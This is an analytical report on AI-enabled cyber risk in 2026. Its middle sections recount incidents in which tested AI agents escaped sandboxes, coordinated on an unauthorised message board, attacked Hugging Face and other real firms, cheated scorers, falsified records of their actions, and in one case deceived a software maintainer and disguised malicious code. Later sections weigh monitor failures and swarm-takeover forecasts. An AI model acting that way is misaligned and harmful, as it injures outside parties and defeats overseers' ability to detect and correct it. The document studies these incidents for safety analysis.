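The restriction disadvantages everyone outside the group. A small hospital can't use the model to check its own systems, so it has to wait for its suppliers to find and fix the flaws. RUSI's commentary adds that countries may come to depend on a few foreign companies and could lose access because of prices, safety rules or export controls. OpenAI's approach gives more defenders access, but its safeguards have to withstand many more attackers.

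Neither approach stops other developers from catching up. RUSI's commentary describes Mythos as part of a class of capabilities likely to spread, with the greatest disruption expected before defenders adapt.

### How long safeguards can carry the argument

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. If so, an open-weight model comparable to the Astra of September 2026 would arrive between January and early March 2027, and an equivalent of Mythos Preview should already have appeared between August and October 2026. The NCSC's forecast for 2027 allows for later dates. These dates are rough because the gap may be wider in hacking than in other skills, especially if developers try to keep it wider.

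Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking skills by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

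Most of the improvement presumably came from the model becoming better at programming and reasoning in general, which no developer wants to remove. Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November, so others can now train the model further, including on the sort of material Moonshot left out. Leaving it out was still worthwhile, since it makes misuse a little harder and the model is apparently still strong. But it delays the spread of hacking ability by weeks or months at most, and other developers don't have to do the same.

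Safeguards on the best closed models can therefore hold back only the abilities that open-weight models don't have yet, which at present means about four to six months of progress. Once open-weight models can do what Astra could do in September 2026, OpenAI's safeguards will no longer hold back those abilities, though they will still hold back the newer abilities of its later models. Before then, defenders have to find and patch the flaws that a model like Astra would find. OpenAI wants them to use up its $1 billion subsidy within six months, which is about as long as they are likely to have, but many organisations take longer than that to replace old equipment.

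This challenges the uplift reading more than the others. In April 2025 OpenAI could say that its models posed no severe cyber risk even without safeguards. By September 2026 it claimed only that the safeguards made the risk small enough. The autonomy reading is challenged less, because the signs that Astra might attack outsiders unasked come from simulations that it may have recognised as simulations. The historical reading is unaffected. Once anyone can download a model as capable as Astra, defenders of the uplift reading will need to argue that such a model could not help someone cause a catastrophe even without safeguards, although OpenAI set its Critical threshold on the assumption that it could.

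## When models under test entered real systems

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI disclosed and analysed attacks that, unlike the criminal and state campaigns, nobody had intended. Testers had told models to hack something as an exercise, and the models targeted companies and people who had no part in it. These cases bear on the autonomy reading because they show what models did to real systems without a human attacker.

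### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in exploiting software flaws, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and into part of OpenAI's research network.

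METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, studied about 1,300 transcripts from the week of the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every exercise. But they wrongly thought the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent got its answer, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

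At least some agents recognised that Hugging Face was a real company. One noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and weighed this against its goal. Another hesitated until a fellow agent told it to go ahead, and a few refused to take part.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, some of which Sol agents copied into a public dataset. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm. An OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant that activity was. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI later found that the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before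 the break-in.

### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs from its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. In August its staff came across a fourth, from January, which the first review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

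In all four cases, the model's task was a capture-the-flag challenge against a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access and did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. But a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open.

| Model | What it stated about its surroundings | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
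| Internal research model | A replica of the whole internet, until it realised its mistake | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that it assumed was part of the test | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet studied in depth | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task |

The internal model may have stopped by chance. When Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the same task, it usually continued the attack.

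### The AISI test, Meta and Google

UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

The most serious incident was an attempt by Mythos 5 to get malicious code accepted into a stranger's public software project. It used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly questioned the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. In its reasoning, it described the people it was deceiving as characters in the exercise. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. But AISI described the margin between failure and success as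 narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on whether people were alert. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear to have no legitimate solution. That can't fully explain the model's behavior, since it did the same thing in some runs where it had everything it needed.

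Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. The cause was a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A second Reuters story, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, cites a report that the model changed the company's internal systems. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement brief and vague. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May, according to a news report quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). News coverage of both cases gave little detail on how the models had interpreted their surroundings or how the companies had noticed the hacks.

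The security company Irregular ran the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, so these cases are partly the same containment failure repeated. They are more independent as evidence about the models, because three companies had trained the models separately. All of the models attacked real targets when they had the chance.

Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to break-ins, about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The most likely reason for the gap is that few of Anthropic's runs combined a very hard task with an open connection that the model had noticed. The low figure is therefore weak evidence of how a model will act when it is stuck on a task and knows of an open connection.

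### What the developers think went wrong

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September the company had changed its mind and admitted that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even though this may cause harm. The evidence for biased reasoning is fairly good. When researchers showed the same information to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could apparently tell the difference when it had no task to continue.

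In its four cases, Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. However, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the conduct in AISI's test as severe overreach and dishonesty. OpenAI's agents also falsified some records of their own actions to fool the automatic scorer. The investigators found that the falsification rarely seemed intended to deceive people, but human reviewers would have read the same records.

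OpenAI attributes the incidents partly to agents cheating for reward and persisting at tasks that looked impossible. Its training may have encouraged the cheating, since agents were sometimes rewarded after probing systems they should have left alone. OpenAI also found that agents picked up goals from each other, and that some set aside their own exercises to collect access and information for the group. Of all the incidents, this came closest to the models forming a plan of their own, though it grew out of a shared goal of passing a test.

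### Telling the model that its target was real

AISI later tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known more. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July attack in a simulation, at the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code. They added up to 16 statements to its notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run.

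A direct order worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Similarly, in AISI's earlier simulations, telling GPT-6 Astra not to access the internet nearly eliminated its attacks on outsiders. Clear rules about scope are therefore an easy and useful precaution. But nobody can list every outside system a model should leave alone, and 3 in 25 is a high failure rate for an explicit prohibition.

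The researchers then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason given when it stopped short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
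| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's models behaved much better after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's behaved worse from one generation to the next. Both trends are uncertain. Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so it might treat real strangers differently. The newer Claude models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

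The rates also depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's recreation of its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The same two models scored 1% and 0.3% in AISI's scenarios. Both sets of results support the claim that the newer Claude models are better than Mythos 5, but neither gives a reliable real-world rate.

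### Small, noticed and correctable

A defender of the moderate view can point out that no service went down for the public and nobody died. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar called the Hugging Face break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and drew the same lesson from Anthropic's cases. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its ordinary products.

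The harm was small, and much of the cause was correctable. The claim that people noticed has less support. AISI found its case in three days, but Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case, and found it only because it went looking. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Monitoring is improving, and Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour. But another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

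Critics worry about the same conduct in a stronger model. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, argues that future failures will have far greater consequences, and a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warns that a future model could compromise critical infrastructure. AISI's table gives these critics some support. When Mythos 5 held back, it was mostly because an obstacle stopped it, and fewer obstacles would stop a more capable model. But the newer Claude models mostly gave better reasons for stopping, which is what one would want to see if training can fix the problem.

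In 2025, Cotra thought that models at the start of crunch time might not be very dangerous. She later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and found it far more severe than she had expected. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover because of the number of agents, their cooperation and their willingness to deceive. A later group of agents might cooperate and deceive in the same way to stay hidden inside an AI company and gradually take control of its security and research.

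Her estimate is a judgement about motives and teamwork, and the remaining steps include some that no agent has attempted, such as staying hidden for months while people search for it. But she also noted that these agents were hardly trying to hide from people. The moderate case depends on developers noticing each failure in time to correct it, and the incidents provide little evidence about how well they would do this with agents that were trying to hide.

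### Compared with criminal misuse

A model that deletes a company's records does the company the same harm even if the model was only taking a test. The same defences also help against both models under test and real attackers. A careful maintainer would have refused the malicious code if a criminal had sent it, and Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked its three main incidents.

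The largest difference from a criminal attack is that the developers wanted their models to stop. They also controlled the machines and had the full records, whereas a criminal pays for the computing, hides his activity and tries again when something fails. Neither a ransom nor a blackout would have helped the models complete their tests, but many of OpenAI's agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right answer, because they predicted that the scorer would reject it. A criminal also usually has some reason for choosing a victim, and may avoid targets that would bring the police or an army after him. Opus 4.7, however, attacked a company because its name resembled that of a fictional one. A model that chooses targets this carelessly could get into a hospital's network without anyone having decided to put a hospital at risk.

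Testers had also told all these models to hack something. Anthropic thinks models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a cyberattack. But OpenAI's agents had begun exchanging unauthorised messages during training in May, before the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The incidents could fall under California's cyber clause because no person approved the models' actions, but the harm was far below the law's threshold.

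## What experts expect and what would change the verdict

Tests and attack reports describe existing models. The moderate view is also a claim about timing, so judging how long it will stay true depends partly on forecasts.

Some forecasters have seen secret intelligence or unreleased models, so they may know things that nobody has published. Many also gain if people believe them. One way to weigh a warning is to ask how much likelier the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real than if it weren't:

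odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

A predictable warning is weak evidence, even when the speaker is sincere. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. By Bayes' rule, a warning from an agency that warns about 80% of real dangers and 20% of imaginary ones raises that chance to about 31%. A warning from a company that warns about 90% of real dangers and 60% of imaginary ones raises it only to about 14%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for any speaker. Several warnings based on the same incident also shouldn't count as independent evidence.

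### What governments expect

The leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned on 22 June 2026 that frontier models would pose a greater risk than expected. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes their warning that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". The quotation is more cautious than the headline because it is only about how quickly assumptions go out of date.

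These agencies read classified intelligence and receive reports from victims in every sector, which no AI company can match. They also have budgets to defend, and they risk more blame for staying silent before a disaster than for raising a false alarm. Still, their forecast has held up fairly well so far, since the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks within five months.

In *Cyber chief*, a November news release, the NCSC said Britain faces AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years. The agency blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses that AI could find, and called for urgent investment.

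This forecast is more modest than it sounds. More than 200 incidents a year already affect British infrastructure and its suppliers. The forecast would come true if criminals used AI-powered malware to lock one water company's office computers, even if the water supply continued. It could therefore be right without contradicting any reading of the moderate view.

### What AI companies expect

On 27 August the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations published an open letter about cyber defence. They thought hospitals, technology firms and others might soon face sophisticated AI-enabled attacks (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). They also feared that attacks would accelerate faster than defenders could respond (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI, 100+ Firms Warn AI Cyberattacks Could Surge Within Months*).

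The signatories wanted governments, technology providers and AI developers to expand funding, tools, access to models and practical support for infrastructure operators with few resources, according to CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense*. Some signatories sell those tools and models. A small water company needs the help even if they profit from it, but the letter is weak evidence of danger because these companies had good reasons to sign it however serious the danger was.

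In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common control) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

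In January he had given cyberattacks one paragraph, which was about people misusing AI. The later warning was about agents that nobody had told to attack, so the two essays conflict less than they seem to. He also still measured the harm in dollars. The damage he described would be severe by OpenAI's definition, but it is compatible with his ranking of cyber below biology.

Amodei wrote about what a swarm could be capable of and gave no probability that one would do it, so he would not be proved wrong if none had done it by September 2027. He also hoped to gain time "before models reach critical levels of capability", which implies that the models of September 2026 had not reached them. On this reading, Amodei still accepted the moderate view of existing models but thought it might stop being true as early as March 2027.

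Amodei's remedy was for companies to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, but the later steps depend on other companies and on governments. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman largely agreed within hours and promised evaluators the same access. Industry leaders rarely ask their industry to slow down, which makes the warning more credible than a sales pitch. But Amodei also argued that coordination would let developers slow down without losing commercial advantage, and he wanted governments to make Anthropic's competitors match its commitment.

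*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) relays a bolder forecast from October. According to Axios, AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major AI catastrophe, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet access or even power and water. Unlike Amodei's worry, this forecast is about an event, so it will have failed if no such catastrophe has happened by October 2027.

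Lawson considers this warning the latest version of a prediction that has been wrong for thirty years, that catastrophe is inevitable and Washington will act only afterward. He also objects that the news media treat serious people's worry as evidence for the threat.

His history gives a starting point for an estimate. When something has never happened in *n* years, a simple rule puts the chance of it happening next year at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). For thirty years that is 1 in 32, or about 3%. The rule assumes that next year will be like the previous thirty, which the companies deny. AISI's tests partly support the companies, since no model could have done in 2024 what Astra did in 2026. But the tests measured ability, and a forecast of a blackout must also account for whether an attacker would want to cause one.

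### Security experts who doubt the worst cases

Many security specialists reacted badly to these warnings. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who leads threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, took the summer's incidents seriously but complained that people were using cybersecurity "essentially as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments" (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). He objected to the reasoning that an AI able to hack everything could control everything, and would therefore kill everyone. The history of cyberattacks supports him on the step from control to harm, because hackers have often controlled important systems and done little lasting damage.

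Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called Amodei's forecast "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the exploitation would work, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape law enforcement. The complaint is fair, since nobody can check an undescribed mechanism. But a full explanation might help attackers, so it probably doesn't belong in a public essay. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposed could examine it in private, and their opinion would be better evidence than his.

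Other critics pointed to physical limits. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, told CBS News that people could not unplug a frontier model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, replied that the chance of such an escape was zero, because the most capable models need machines that "are functionally supercomputers" and exist almost only in datacentres.

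Tait's argument is convincing for a model that moves itself onto office computers. It applies less well to agents that stay on their developer's machines and attack from there, as OpenAI's did in July. Someone can switch those machines off, but only after noticing the attack, and OpenAI was slow to notice.

Money is another limit. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists. Lee called a swarm of agents' need for models and computing power "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs little to run because it uses other people's devices. A company can cut off a swarm's access to a commercial model, and attackers who use an open one still have to pay for the computing.

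A rough calculation shows how much cost limits a large group of AI agents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, or about $11 an hour. At that rate, 1,200 agents, the number that used the message board in July, would cost around $314,000 a day and $115 million a year. Few gangs could afford that for long, but a state could. A developer's own agents would be spending the developer's money without anyone having decided to pay for an attack. Agents might also build an ordinary self-spreading program, which needs no model once it is finished. Sabin reports that researchers at the company Calif used AI to help build one that could hijack WeChat accounts and spread to a victim's contacts without a click.

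Some of this dispute is about the word "entire". Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought taking over the whole internet was nearly impossible because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies, and she asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thought persistent swarms could already cause "many billions in damage" by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Both can be right, since NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage while affecting far less than the whole internet.

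Nearly all these people work for security companies, which usually profit from alarm, so the doubters among them are somewhat more credible. They know from experience how attacks fail and how defenders catch them. But they probably know less than Amodei does about unreleased models, and their experience with human attackers may mislead them about AI agents.

### Industrial systems and the complaint about distraction

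Robert M. Lee (not Rob T. Lee) runs Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems. In September, Lee (2026) wrote in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that adversaries were already operating inside industrial environments and that state-backed groups were mapping the control loops that keep physical equipment running. He complained that companies focused on office networks and AI models, while the security of industrial systems lagged far behind.

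Dragos sells the kind of protection he recommends, but he also knows this area much better than most people who forecast blackouts. His account gives some support to the moderate view, because groups already inside these systems have mostly chosen not to damage them. It is also worrying, because these groups seem to be collecting detailed knowledge of particular plants. Physical damage has been hard partly because attackers lacked that knowledge, and a model could put it to use.

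In mid-September Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra briefed American senators on the dangers of AI. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Rob T. Lee (2026) objected that nobody from cybersecurity, forensics or incident response was in the room. People who remove intruders from networks are well placed to judge whether a botnet could survive, which was one of the gaps Ciaran Martin found in Amodei's argument. Lee's weaker point was to ask which of the people worried about AI were cashing out their retirement accounts. That is a poor test, since someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster still has to save for the 90% chance that it doesn't happen.

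The complaint that worst cases distract from present harm is about where attention and money should go, so it doesn't show that the worst cases are unlikely. The two sides recommend much of the same work, because a hospital that replaces its old equipment is safer from both a teenage hacker and a swarm of AI agents. They differ mainly over whether developers should slow down. Matt Hartman, a former official at the American cybersecurity agency CISA, told Johnson that companies could monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, though this loses some capability and speed. Those controls would have prevented most of the summer's incidents, but they don't restrain a criminal running an open-weight model.

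### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Dave Chismon of the NCSC thought attackers would benefit more from AI than defenders in the short run, largely because they get quick feedback and can tolerate mistakes. Alexander Martin reports that Chismon cited security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones. Chismon joked that a board might see little difference between an attack and a botched repair, except that it can reprimand the person who botched the repair.

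The NCSC published a framework for deciding which defensive actions to automate, based on each action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Chismon suggested starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. His agency is building a system of agents called Cyber Shield to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and national infrastructure. That makes his acknowledgement that nobody had yet made autonomous defence safe enough to use fairly persuasive.

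The case for defenders starts with the fact that they have the source code, can search a product before attackers get a copy, and can remove a flaw for good. An attacker who finds the same flaw can use it only until somebody patches it. Defenders also don't need to find every flaw, a point made by the researcher who stopped WannaCry in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). He argues, in response to security vendors who say that only AI can stop the fastest attacks, that self-spreading programs already moved at machine speed in 2017 and that familiar defences can stop them without AI. But WannaCry also shows a weakness in this argument, because the precautions existed in May 2017 and dozens of hospital trusts had not taken them.

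Finding a flaw first is therefore not enough, and a simple model shows why. Suppose attackers find a given flaw at an average rate of *a* per year and defenders at a rate of *d*, independently and at random, and that defenders need a time *F* to get the fix installed everywhere. Then:

chance that the fix arrives before attackers find the flaw = *d* ÷ (*a* + *d*) × e^(−*aF*)

The fraction is the chance that defenders find the flaw first. The remaining factor is the chance that attackers don't find it while the fix is on its way.

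Attackers can gain even if AI speeds up both sides' search for software flaws equally, unless repairs also get faster. For example, if attackers would take ten years on average to find a flaw, defenders search three times as fast, and a fix takes three months, attackers get to use the flaw in about 27% of cases. If AI made both sides twenty times faster at finding flaws but repairs still took three months, that share would rise to about 55%, even though defenders would still find the flaw first three times out of four. Cutting the repair time to a week would bring it back down to 28%.

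If AI helps attackers and defenders equally in searching for flaws, attackers gain more as long as repair stays slow. The model probably understates this advantage, because attackers can use a published patch to locate the flaw it fixes. Google has already found a system that turned patches into exploits without human involvement.

The result may reverse over a longer period. If developers use the best models to check software before they release it, and organisations eventually install the patches for old products, attackers will have fewer flaws left to find. That is a plausible route to the structural advantage the NCSC expects defenders to keep. It depends on new code not adding flaws faster than people remove old ones, and on the kind of cheap technology the NCSC complained about, some of which no longer gets patches.

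### Observations that would move the verdict

Forecasts matter less once people can observe what was forecast. In the table, "up" means the observation would be evidence of more danger than the moderate view allows, and "down" means the opposite. "Published" marks an observation that a source named as a forecast, a threat or missing evidence. "Inferred" marks one that follows from the evidence but no cited source proposed as a test.

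| Observation | Danger | Reading it bears on | Status in December 2026 | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI-assisted attack stops an essential service for weeks | Up | Historical and uplift | None reported; the European Commission's personnel systems were disrupted for over ten days | Published as a company forecast, relayed by Lawson; "for weeks" is inferred |
| Attackers with little skill use novel exploits against many victims | Up | Uplift | Not seen at scale; Google helped prevent one planned mass attack | Published in part: OpenAI's Critical level concerns lone actors |
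| Models get through networks whose staff are watching for intruders | Up | Uplift, and whether a model could act alone | Not tested in AISI's hardest range | Published: AISI named the gap |
| Somebody releases an open-weight model at the Critical level | Up | Uplift | None reported; possible from early 2027 | Inferred from OpenAI's threshold and AISI's estimate of the lag |
| A swarm keeps attacking after its developer tries to stop it | Up | Autonomy | None reported | Inferred from the warning by Amodei |
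| An agent attacks outsiders during ordinary work and hides it | Up | Autonomy | Attacks on outsiders reported in hacking tests | Inferred |
| Most organisations install patches before attackers can exploit the flaws | Down | Uplift | Not shown | Inferred |
| A year passes with open Critical-level models and no rise in losses | Down | Uplift | The year has not begun | Inferred |

A long blackout would be the most dramatic of these observations, but it could be hard to interpret. Investigators would have to show that the attackers used AI and would probably have failed without it. A blackout caused by a state with hundreds of skilled hackers might provide little evidence of uplift, even if it did enough damage to end the historical reading. The evidence would be much stronger if three people with no record of serious hacking caused the same blackout.

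Researchers could test whether models succeed against alert defenders sooner than they could make the other observations, because they don't have to wait for an attacker. AISI could put a professional security team on a range and measure how often a model reaches its goal before the team removes it. One test would not be enough, since teams and networks differ so much. But if models won most of the time on several different networks, the main remaining reassurance from Zero Energy would be gone. If the defenders nearly always won, MalwareTech's confidence in familiar defences would look justified, at least for organisations that can pay for a good team.

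If an open-weight model reached the Critical level, the moderate view could no longer rely on safeguards and would have to rest on the difficulty of causing lasting damage, the small number of people who want to cause it, and the strength of defenders. Such a model would also start the one-year period in the table's last row, though it would not by itself show that catastrophe was likely.

A year without a catastrophe would be weaker evidence of safety than many people expect. Suppose someone thinks open models of this kind are equally likely to create a 20% or a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. After one such year, the 20% estimate would still have a probability of about 45%. Financial losses from cyberattacks are a more sensitive measure. If weak attackers had gained that much ability, hospitals, councils and small companies should start losing more money long before anyone causes a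 national blackout. Flat losses wouldn't rule out the danger, though, because spies could be saving their best exploits for a war, or defenders could have spent heavily to keep up.
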